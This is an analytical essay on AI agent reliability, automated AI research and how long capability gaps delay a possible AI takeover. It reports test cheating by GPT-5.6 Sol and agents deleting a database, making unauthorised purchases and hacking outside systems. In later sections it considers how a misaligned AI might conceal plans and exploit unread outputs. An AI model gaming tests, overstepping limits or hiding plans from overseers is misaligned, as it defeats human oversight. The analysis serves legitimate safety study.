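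## Commercial pressure to make agents reliable

An agent that negotiates well but sometimes gives everything away would be useless to most businesses. Customers need reliability as well as ability from an agent, so AI companies have a strong commercial reason to provide both. A takeover would need reliability too, because a long plan gives an AI many chances to make a mistake.

### How small errors add up

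Suppose that a job takes 100 steps, that an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and that any mistake ruins the job. The agent then succeeds with a probability of

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Now suppose that it notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten. Only one step in 1,000 goes wrong for good, and the probability of success is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

In general, the probability is (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*n*, where *e* is the chance of a mistake at each step, *c* is the share of mistakes the agent repairs and *n* is the number of steps. The table uses *e* = 1%.

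| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | Almost 0% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

A customer who needs 90% success on a 100-step job can't use an agent that repairs half its mistakes, but can just about use one that repairs nine in ten. To that customer, the gap seems to close suddenly, even if the agent gradually got better at catching mistakes and no better at the work itself.

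In real work, some steps are much harder than others, and an agent that checks its own work may miss a mistake for the same reason it made it. Mollick's teams of Fable agents caught many small errors while their rulebook grew to 87,500 words. Checking can also make the work worse if the agent changes steps that were right.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons show how much a model's performance depends on the success rate you ask for.

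| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older set of tasks) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer set) | At least 16 h | 3 h 06 min |

The 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 was a record when METR published it in December 2025, but its 80% horizon was about the same as older models', according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. It was much better than they were at long tasks but no more dependable on short ones. Less than five months later, METR published an 80% horizon for Mythos Preview that was nearly seven times as long as Opus 4.5's. The two measurements used different sets of tasks, so the ratio is rough, but it's good evidence that reliability can improve quickly.

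Many businesses need agents that succeed more than 80% of the time. Extending METR's curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% success gives a time horizon of about seven seconds, but this isn't a serious estimate. Another curve fits the data almost as well, and the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that it typically gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring 99% properly would take many more tasks, most of them very short. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow much as those at 50% and 80% do, but nobody has checked whether they do.

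The 50% figures have also become hard to measure. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, so METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

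Cheating caused an even wider range of estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model sometimes exploited bugs in the tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Sol's 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR scored those attempts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR doesn't trust any of these numbers.

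Unlike most real work, the tasks also have clear instructions and can be scored by a computer. An employee often has to find out what the task is and deal with other people. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these differences make forecasts based on METR's chart far too optimistic. He compares the forecasts with OpenAI's data on its own employees' use of AI, in which the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. However, four months is a short period, and employees may give better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

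METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. But they rated the designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

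### Can't do it, or can't do it every time?

A model with a 50% success rate might succeed at each task half the time, or it might always succeed at half the tasks and always fail the rest. METR found that GPT-5 was somewhere in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

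So perfect reliability would have raised GPT-5's success rate on these tasks only to about two-thirds. The other third of the tasks would have required new abilities, or at least a different approach.

In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord suggested that an agent might have the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying. If so, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 4 h 49 min would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but its measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes.

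Ord withdrew the idea in February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. That would be encouraging for anyone who wants agents to do very long jobs. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't support Hamilton's conclusion. If an agent tends to fail quickly at some tasks and rarely at others, most of the attempts still going after an hour are at the easy tasks, so the overall failure rate falls even if the rate within each task stays constant.

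Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these possibilities. In the simplest version of Ord's model, succeeding four times in a row is as likely as succeeding once at a task four times as long, so the horizon for succeeding all four times should be four times shorter. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found the horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Attempts at the same task therefore tend to succeed or fail together more than the model predicts.

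Zhao's own tests don't clearly support a falling failure rate for any model, and for five leading models in METR's older data they suggest a rising one. But the tests rely on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and how long a task takes people may be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nobody yet knows whether an agent that gets through the first day of a month-long plan has passed the part where it is most likely to fail.

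### Direct tests of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from ability. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two sets of tasks. One set required web browsing and work with files, and the other required handling customer-service requests such as refunds and changed bookings.

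The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent how confident it was. Their measure of consistency is

*C* = average of (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest gets the top score of 1. An agent that solves every task 60% of the time gets 0.04, even though both have the same success rate.

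Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any in the more open-ended tasks. Newer models estimated their overall chance of success more accurately and broke the customer-service rules less often. But they were still inconsistent, and on the open-ended tasks they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the request.

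These results are compatible with the jump in 80% horizons because the consistency score measures how predictable an agent's results are, not how often it succeeds. An agent that solves every task 90% of the time scores 0.64, while one that always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the other half scores higher, even though the first would be more useful for most jobs. So the finding means that models' results haven't become much more predictable, but the models could still be failing far less often. Rabanser and colleagues also tested each set of tasks with only one kind of agent software, and their models predate Fable 5 and Astra.

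*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs by nine models and found that, on tasks hard enough to cause errors, success kept falling as the number of steps grew. It warns that a passing test at the usual length "tells you almost nothing about what happens twenty steps further out". In *Staying on Task* (2026), performance fell by an average of 62.8% as the input grew from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000. The models seemed to understand what to do but lost track of where they were.

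Developers can train for reliability, though. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), an agent learned from recordings of a more capable system at work. After training on short recordings, it solved 24 tasks at least once, but 15 of them only once or twice in eight tries. Training on longer recordings mostly turned occasional successes into repeatable ones. Some tasks needed 20 to 33 rounds of trial and adjustment, which the short recordings rarely showed.

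### Who wants reliable agents

Unreliability was the most common concern about AI in an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, cited by Rabanser and colleagues. They also describe some expensive failures. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares.

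Such failures make companies hesitant even when models set new records. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued in May 2026 that Mythos Preview's time horizon wouldn't by itself persuade American businesses to let agents take over work. That suggests unreliability is holding back sales, which gives AI companies a reason to make agents more reliable.

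Demand for reliable agents is uneven. In *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), the analysis firm SemiAnalysis predicts that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come mostly from fields where very capable AI earns a high return. Its test covers 11 of them, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance and AI research, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12%. If SemiAnalysis is right, companies will work hardest on a few kinds of reliability and may neglect others for years.

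AI companies also use their own models. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Such self-reported estimates are probably too high. Even so, a company that saves its researchers a lot of time with AI has a reason to make agents reliable, whether or not anyone else buys them.

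It is less clear how much all this effort costs. Greenblatt guesses that AI companies spend 5% to 10% as much on data as on computing. Their computing bills are so large that even 5% would pay for a lot of training aimed at the problems customers complain about.

### Reverse salients

Mollick explains the effect of this pressure with a term from the historian Thomas Hughes, who found that the development of electrical systems often stalled because of one technical or social problem. Hughes called this a "reverse salient", after the military term for a section of the front line that has fallen behind the rest. Such a problem attracts effort because fixing it lets the whole system move forward.

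The earlier example of ten abilities shows why. Nine had a 95% chance of being good enough and one had a 10% chance, which gave an overall chance of about 6%. Raising the weak one to 20% doubles the overall chance to nearly 13%, while making one of the strong ones perfect adds about a third of a percentage point.

In One Useful Thing, Mollick gives presentation slides as an example of a bottleneck being removed. For more than a year, models had been able to summarise a book and plan the slides, but they had to write code to draw them, and the results were dull. Google then released an image generator called Nano Banana Pro, which could draw a whole slide as a picture with readable text. The models could suddenly make good slides in almost any style. Mollick expects more of these "lurches", and advises people to watch the bottlenecks instead of the benchmarks.

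His account fits what happened in mathematics, where models improved quickly once AI companies treated it as an obstacle. It also gives a reason to expect the last gaps to close faster than the first, since companies put increasing effort into a shrinking number of problems.

But a problem attracts this effort only if people can see it and fix it. Faster drug discovery, for example, still depends on clinical trials, which take time however good the AI is. Slides are an easy case, because anyone can tell at a glance that a slide looks better. A company would find it harder to notice that its agent was missing half of the important questions in a negotiation, and harder still to write a test for it.

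### Paying for human checks instead

Customers could also buy something cheaper than reliability. Suppose that a job takes a person two hours and that an agent gets it right 80% of the time. If a person can check the result in ten minutes and redo the failures, the job takes an average of 34 minutes of human time:

10 + 0.2 × 120 = 34.

An agent with a 99% success rate would cut this to about 11 minutes. That is worth having, but the unreliable agent has already saved the customer 86 minutes. This may be why so many programmers use AI. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because a person approves the work before it takes effect.

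If checking takes 90 minutes instead, the unreliable agent saves only six minutes, while an agent that didn't need checking would save almost the whole two hours. So the commercial reward for reliability is greatest where work is hard to check, which is also where reliability is hardest to train.

Customers can also choose narrow tools. A travel company might prefer an agent that can only change bookings, with ordinary software blocking refunds above a certain amount. Such a product could be very reliable even if the underlying model didn't improve, and its reliability wouldn't help an AI pursuing a plan of its own.

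### Narayanan and Cotra on learning from real work

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of the reliability study, thinks the outside world limits how fast agents can improve. He debated this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025) with Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used for his army of AI copies.

Narayanan argues that agents have to learn to handle unusual cases, and that much of this learning has to happen inside real organisations doing real work. That takes time, and few customers want to be test subjects. Mistakes also matter more in some jobs than others. He found tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop online, because a bad paragraph does less harm than a bad purchase.

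Cotra replied that reliability may depend on one or two missing abilities, above all noticing and correcting mistakes and learning from few examples. AI may already be superhuman at some tasks, such as coding, but worse than people at these abilities. If it reached human level at them, agents might become reliable at many jobs without years of practice at each. She suggested that ten million attempts at video games might reduce the number of real examples an AI needs to become a lawyer from ten million to 10,000. She also thought AI's uneven abilities might even out all at once.

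In terms of the earlier formula, Cotra expects the share of mistakes an agent repairs to rise for all kinds of tasks. Narayanan has good reason to doubt this, because an agent has to know what counts as a mistake. An agent in Toner's university finance office could check its arithmetic perfectly and still follow guidance that everyone else there knows is out of date. But an agent that learned quickly from a few corrections and kept good notes might need only weeks in the office to learn this.

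Cotra and Narayanan agreed on some useful tests. Cotra asked whether Narayanan would change his mind if a small team built an agent that could reliably plan a wedding by checking everything three times, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He said that would be "super convincing", but he had seen no sign that more computing power alone could solve the problem. He also said a general assistant that could send emails and book flights out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would be a big shift.

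Agents have clearly improved since then, but they probably haven't passed that second test. The inconsistent results on everyday tasks that UA.News described support Narayanan's view of the pace so far. They are weaker evidence about Cotra's main claim, because she expected a sudden change once the missing abilities arrived, and Narayanan accepted that the gap could close quickly.

Cotra also proposed watching how AI companies use agents internally. Narayanan agreed that he would change many of his views if those agents were leading teams and moving large sums of money. METR has since spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that people still directed the work and mostly used AI as a research assistant, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. METR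 also reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra, who now works at METR, read the report as a sign that AI is already dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's findings are closer to what she feared than to what Narayanan expected, but they don't show the handover of authority that he said would change his views.

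### What customers need and what a takeover needs

Commercial pressure would close the gaps that matter for a takeover only if customers wanted the same abilities, and to a large extent they do. A company that lets an agent run a project for a month needs it to plan, keep track of what it has done, recover from setbacks and work without supervision. Skill in many of the fields in SemiAnalysis's test, such as cybersecurity and AI research, would also help an AI trying to gain control.

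Customers have much less reason to pay for an agent that hides its plans from its supervisors than for a reliable one, and they would pay to stop it hiding them. Agents might still get better at concealment because skills transfer from other training, or because an AI that understands people well enough to sell to them also understands what they would find suspicious. But developers wouldn't give concealment the direct attention they give to a weakness that holds back the whole system.

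A takeover would also require a different standard of reliability from commercial use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures by agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A shop might accept an agent that sends one parcel in 1,000 to the wrong address. An AI hiding a plan might survive a thousand clumsy emails, but not one that revealed the plan. Its success would depend on avoiding the rare mistakes that matter, which an average success rate does little to measure.

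An AI attempting a takeover would also face people trying to make it fail. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks from their tests and studied ordinary problems such as broken tools and reworded requests. Businesses need some protection from fraudsters who try to trick their agents, and that pressure could make agents much harder to fool. But a developer, unlike a fraudster, can also inspect an agent's reasoning, retrain it or switch it off.

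### Pauses in 2026

Safety concerns countered some of this commercial pressure in 2026. After several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside systems, OpenAI paused some of its training and shelved a planned public release. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

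So far, the pauses seem to have had little effect on progress. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, and METR estimated that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That estimate covers only one company, and nobody knows how fast progress would have been without the pauses. But a delay of a few weeks makes little difference when METR's time horizons have doubled about every four months.

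Longer pauses, or limits on what agents may do outside tests, could matter more. If Narayanan is right that agents have to learn from real work, keeping them out of real organisations would slow their progress even while companies kept training bigger models.

The incidents also make one kind of reliability more valuable, staying within the limits that people set. A company that can't trust its agent to do this may have to delay the agent's release, however good it is at everything else. This gives developers a commercial reason to work on the problem. Success would make an agent less likely to attempt a takeover, and could also lead people to give agents more access.

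## Automated AI research aimed at weak spots

Customers push AI companies to fix the weaknesses that customers notice. Automated AI research could reach further, because AI systems doing the work of AI researchers might repair any weakness that someone pointed them at. Some of the people Toner talked to expect the remaining gaps to close this way. Their argument needs four premises:

1. AI systems become good at AI research while they still lack some abilities that a takeover needs.
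2. Research can repair those missing abilities.
3. No essential step of the research keeps depending on people.
4. The repair is fast.

If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. Even if the argument fails, ordinary research or commercial pressure might still close the gaps more slowly.

### Can a computer check AI research?

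AI has improved fastest at tasks that a computer can score. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode, Greenblatt argued that much of AI research consists of such tasks. A developer can give a model eight graphics chips and ask it to train a tiny language model, about the size of GPT-2 from 2019, to a set standard as quickly as possible. Other exercises might be to train an image generator, or a game-playing model that improves with practice. The model can attempt each exercise many times, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever worked.

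Greenblatt thinks AI research is in some ways easier to practise than mathematics. Mathematicians often can't tell whether they are close to a proof, but someone trying to double the speed of training can see when they are halfway there. Small improvements in training also tend to build on each other, and can add up to a big one.

Patel objected that AI's successes in mathematics are mostly answers to specific questions, such as counterexamples to conjectures. No AI has founded anything like group theory, and he thinks AI research, like mathematics, needs new ways of looking at problems. His example was scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size, data and computing power. Someone had to think of investigating this relationship before anyone could score the answers.

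Greenblatt replied that group theory is one of the greatest achievements in mathematics, whereas scaling laws take very little time to explain. He expects AI researchers to lack intuition about experimental details more than they lack deep ideas.

Patel also asked why, if intelligence speeds up AI research so much, the people trying to build reasoning models in 2022 had to wait for far more computing power. Greenblatt blamed bugs and badly chosen settings, and said that plenty of computing power can make up for such mistakes. AI programmers could help with bugs, but his answer also implies that progress depends partly on computing power, which an AI can't get just by thinking harder.

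The part of AI research that Greenblatt finds hardest to check is very large experiments, where a company gets only a few tries. GPT-4.5, for example, was a big training run that he says people at OpenAI considered "a bit of a bust". He suggests several ways to reduce the problem:

- Companies can train smaller models, which lets them run more experiments.
- They can plant bugs in training software and reward a model for finding them.
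- They can turn the real experiments that an AI runs at work into new training exercises.

He still expects AI to struggle most with choosing which large tests to run, but he thinks practice on smaller ones will transfer well enough.

Greenblatt forecasts that AI will fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031 and beat people at every job in about 2033. But if he saw AI research fully automated, he would expect AI to beat people at every job within about a year.

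### Two attempts at open-ended research

Agents already do well at research with a clear score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several experiments in which agents beat human experts, for instance at speeding up the training of GPT-2-sized models. To test whether agents could also handle questions without a score, Kirgis and colleagues used two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but weren't yet public.

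One paper was about whether researchers can break a model's "personality" into separate traits and control them by changing its parameters. The other was about how to detect that a model for analysing tables has become less accurate, without knowing the right answers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each got one research question, six days, $3,000 of model use, and time on rented graphics chips. They couldn't look up the answers. The human authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

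| | Personality traits | Detecting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Share of the model budget used | Just over a third | About 40% |

The agents handled all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck.

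The agents were much worse at deciding what to do. Both started with reasonable ideas, similar to those of the human authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways to detect errors using the model's internal workings, then concluded that no such method could exist.

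The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human experts later criticized. Across 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a new approach. Fable did something similar with its growing rulebook.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues, who include Narayanan, acknowledge that some core members of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They also couldn't use Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. But a second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways.

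There are also reasons to think agents will improve at this. Trial runs without extended reasoning produced much worse papers. And if AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their scores as a training signal. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

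AI's judgement looks better in other studies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But choosing between options is easier than thinking of them, and the agents in the two case studies seem to have had the most trouble when all their options had failed.

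### What research can repair

A gap can exist because developers lack a good method, the right data, real-world experience, or physical access. Research done entirely on computers can help much more with some of these than with others.

| What is missing | Example | Can computer-based research supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| A method | Learning from experience without losing old skills | Yes, if someone finds the method |
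| Data | Records of how experts negotiate | Partly, by filtering data or creating exercises |
| Real-world experience | Running a company for a year | No, but it can reduce how much an AI needs |
| Physical access | Handling laboratory equipment | No, but simulations and better robot control help |

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop about these questions. One participant, who worked at a leading AI company, had used its internal AI tools to generate about 1,000 training environments, far more than he could have made himself. So AI can already relieve some shortages of data. But Toner and colleagues also warn of a shortage of "last-mile" data, the detailed records a model may need for a particular kind of work. AI companies have plenty of this data about AI research but much less about other industries.

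Real-world experience is harder to speed up because people often learn by trial and error, with each attempt building on the last. If learning to negotiate trade deals takes 20 rounds of practice and each round lasts three weeks, an AI would need 60 weeks, however fast it thinks. Running 1,000 negotiations at once would give it more to learn from in each round, but the other side wouldn't reply any sooner.

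A better learning method could avoid much of this. If an AI learned as much from four rounds as it previously did from 20, the same training would take 12 weeks. Toner and colleagues call this sample efficiency. It's probably the most important thing automated research could improve, because an AI that had it wouldn't need a special dataset for each kind of work.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that an AI that is only good at improving benchmark scores might, while trying to raise them, discover a way for models to keep learning after training. Its narrow skill would then have produced a very broad improvement. But they also find it plausible that AI research agents will make steady progress on benchmarks while remaining worse at finding major breakthroughs. The case studies so far fit this second possibility,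 since the agents did best at engineering and worst when they needed a new idea.

### Knowing whether a repair worked

Researchers also have to notice a weakness and tell whether they have fixed it. Patel imagined GPT-8 building GPT-9 and needing to find out whether GPT-9 was better at politics or running a business. A small test can't show that. OpenAI learned that GPT-4.5 was disappointing only after training it and trying it.

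Greenblatt replied that developers can keep some kinds of task out of training to use as tests, and can also try a new model in various real situations for a few days. These checks would catch many problems, but some weaknesses take longer to appear. Fable's rulebook, for instance, took days to get out of hand, so a short trial might have shown only a careful, productive team of agents.

Kirgis and colleagues made a small attempt to use AI to fix known weak spots. After their trial runs, they gave Fable 5 a full log of what the agents had done and told it to change the software around the model to prevent the same failures. Fable made sweeping changes based on single examples and swapped rules around, but none of this seemed to address the main problems. However, Fable could only change instructions and software, while researchers inside an AI company could also retrain the model.

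### The step that stays slow

Suppose that AI speeds up most of a research project but people still have to do the rest. If *p* is the share of the work that AI does and *s* is how many times faster it does it, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Speed-up if AI's part takes no time |
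|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | No limit |

With 90% of the work automated, a project that used to take a year takes about 40 days, and about 37 of those days are human work. Making the AI even faster would save only a few days. Automating half of the remaining human work would nearly double the project's speed.

Human code review has already become the limiting step at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If we treat the 26% as a share of working time and assume that AI did it 100 times faster, the formula gives an overall speed-up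 of about a third. The true figure could be higher because AI also helps with the other 74%. Anthropic said it hadn't found a sustained doubling of its pace, though METR's later estimate of 1.9 times is close to that.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set its priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The claim is compatible with the case studies, because the agents there struggled most with choosing and defining the question.

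Amdahl's law assumes that the list of tasks stays the same, and it may not. Toner and colleagues describe four different expectations among the people at their workshop:

- **Explosion:** AI automates more and more of the work, and faster progress soon removes whatever is left for people to do.
- **Fizzle:** AI automates most of the work, but new discoveries get harder to make and progress levels off.
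- **Amdahl's law:** some tasks, such as planning new research programmes, stay with people and limit the overall speed.
- **Expanding pie:** research keeps producing new kinds of tasks that only people can do, so they stay essential even if progress is very fast.

Companies can also work around a slow research step, as Greenblatt expects them to do by running more small experiments, or skip it. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that 10,000 automated AI researchers would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, or roughly one part in 10,000. A company in that position can let human review slow everything down, rely on AI-written summaries, or stop checking most of the work. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as quickly as they can. Research might therefore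 stop depending on people before AI can check the work as well as they do, because companies no longer check it.

### Whether progress would feed on itself

A company could automate all its research and still progress slowly if discoveries kept getting harder. Lermen uses a simple equation for the opposite case:

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*

where *C* is AI's ability to do AI research, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Ability then grows exponentially. But a constant *k* means that it grows by the same percentage each year, so this is rapid growth without acceleration. Lermen also notes that the equation ignores possible bottlenecks, such as slow experiments and limited data.

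Cunningham and colleagues work out when progress would speed up by itself, with the same number of human researchers and the same computing power for training. They multiply three quantities:

1. How much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this to 1.
2. How much research effort grows when AI gets one point better on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is the unknown, *x*.
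3. How many points AI gains when algorithms improve. From past models, they estimate this at 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency.

Progress accelerates by itself if 1 × *x* × 6.5 is greater than 1, so *x* must be above about 0.15. That means a model that scores one point higher must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

To estimate the real figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and spreading that over 16 points gives

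4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or about 9% a point. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, so the true average is probably lower still.

A figure below the threshold would still speed things up. Suppose that a discovery makes AI 10 points better, that the improved AI finds another 6 points, and that each further gain is 60% as large as the last, which is roughly the ratio of 9% to 15%. The gains add up to

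10 / (1 − 0.6) = 25 points

and then die out. If each gain were larger than the one before, they would keep growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar ratio and points out that rapid progress can happen while it is below 1. It also warns that the ratio could pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising. If AI had made staff 1.5 times as productive at the halfway point, eight points below Opus 4.8, the increase over the second half would be about 13% a point. Nobody has measured productivity at the halfway point, but the recent value could be this close to the threshold. The other inputs are also uncertain, and one uses data from 2024.

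Computing power could hold progress back even if the ratio did pass 1. Some research suggests that new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case,

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *C* is ability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. With *T* at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 adds nothing more until the company gets more chips.

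Greenblatt's central guess is that automated research would produce four or five years of AI progress in one year. Because computing power couldn't grow nearly as much in that time, he thinks this would take about eight years' worth of better algorithms. He estimates that today's methods could train a model somewhat better than GPT-4, from 2023, with the computing power used for GPT-3, from 2020. So about six years of better methods were worth a little over three years of overall progress, which is roughly consistent with his estimate. This comparison doesn't show that AI could find eight years' worth of improvements in one year, which is the uncertain part. In August 2025, forecasters gave an 8% to 20% chance that effective computing power, one broad measure of progress, would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

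New evidence may not settle this soon. Toner and colleagues found that both optimists and sceptics at the workshop could explain away results that didn't fit their views. Sceptics took models' trouble using a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited general intelligence, while optimists blamed poor software and predicted that models would catch up quickly once it improved.

### Faster research could widen the gaps

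Automated research could speed up without improving the abilities that AI systems still lack for a takeover. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter elsewhere. Only the narrow ones affect whether AI research accelerates by itself. An AI could therefore get better and better at writing efficient software and training small models while its negotiation skills improved at an ordinary pace. They think narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

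If that happened, automated research would make AI's abilities more uneven at first. The weak abilities might still improve enough for a takeover, either because gains in other abilities carried over to them or because researchers later worked on them. How quickly they improved would determine how much longer the gaps protected against a takeover.

Someone also has to choose which weaknesses to fix, and AI companies have little reason to make their systems better at concealment. Lermen argues that automation will help AI safety research less than research on capabilities, because progress in safety is harder to measure. The same difficulty could leave developers unsure whether a new model had become more honest or better at hiding things.

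The AI systems doing the research might choose targets of their own. Toner and colleagues mention that agents with goals their developers didn't want could use automated research to pursue those goals. Such an agent could try to get better at concealment, but it would have to hide that work while it was still bad at hiding things. It would be much more likely to succeed if people had already stopped reading most of what the AI systems wrote.

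## How the order in which abilities arrive sets the length of the window

If automated research mostly improves what AI systems are already good at, the abilities they lack will arrive last, and their existing abilities will keep improving in the meantime. That gives people more time before a takeover becomes possible, but the systems will also be stronger by then.

The protective window opens when a system becomes good enough at the first of the abilities a takeover needs, and closes when it becomes good enough at the last. The surplus is how far its other abilities exceed what a takeover requires when the window closes.

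### A model with three abilities

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a takeover needs abilities A, B and C, each at level 100. A has just reached 100, B is at 75, and both gain 25 points a year. C is at 40 and gains 10 a year.

| Year | A | B | C | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 40 | B and C |
| 1 | 125 | 100 | 50 | C |
| 2 | 150 | 125 | 60 | C |
| 4 | 200 | 175 | 80 | C |
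| 6 | 250 | 225 | 100 | Nothing |

The window lasts six years. When it closes, the system has a surplus of 150 points in A and 125 in B.

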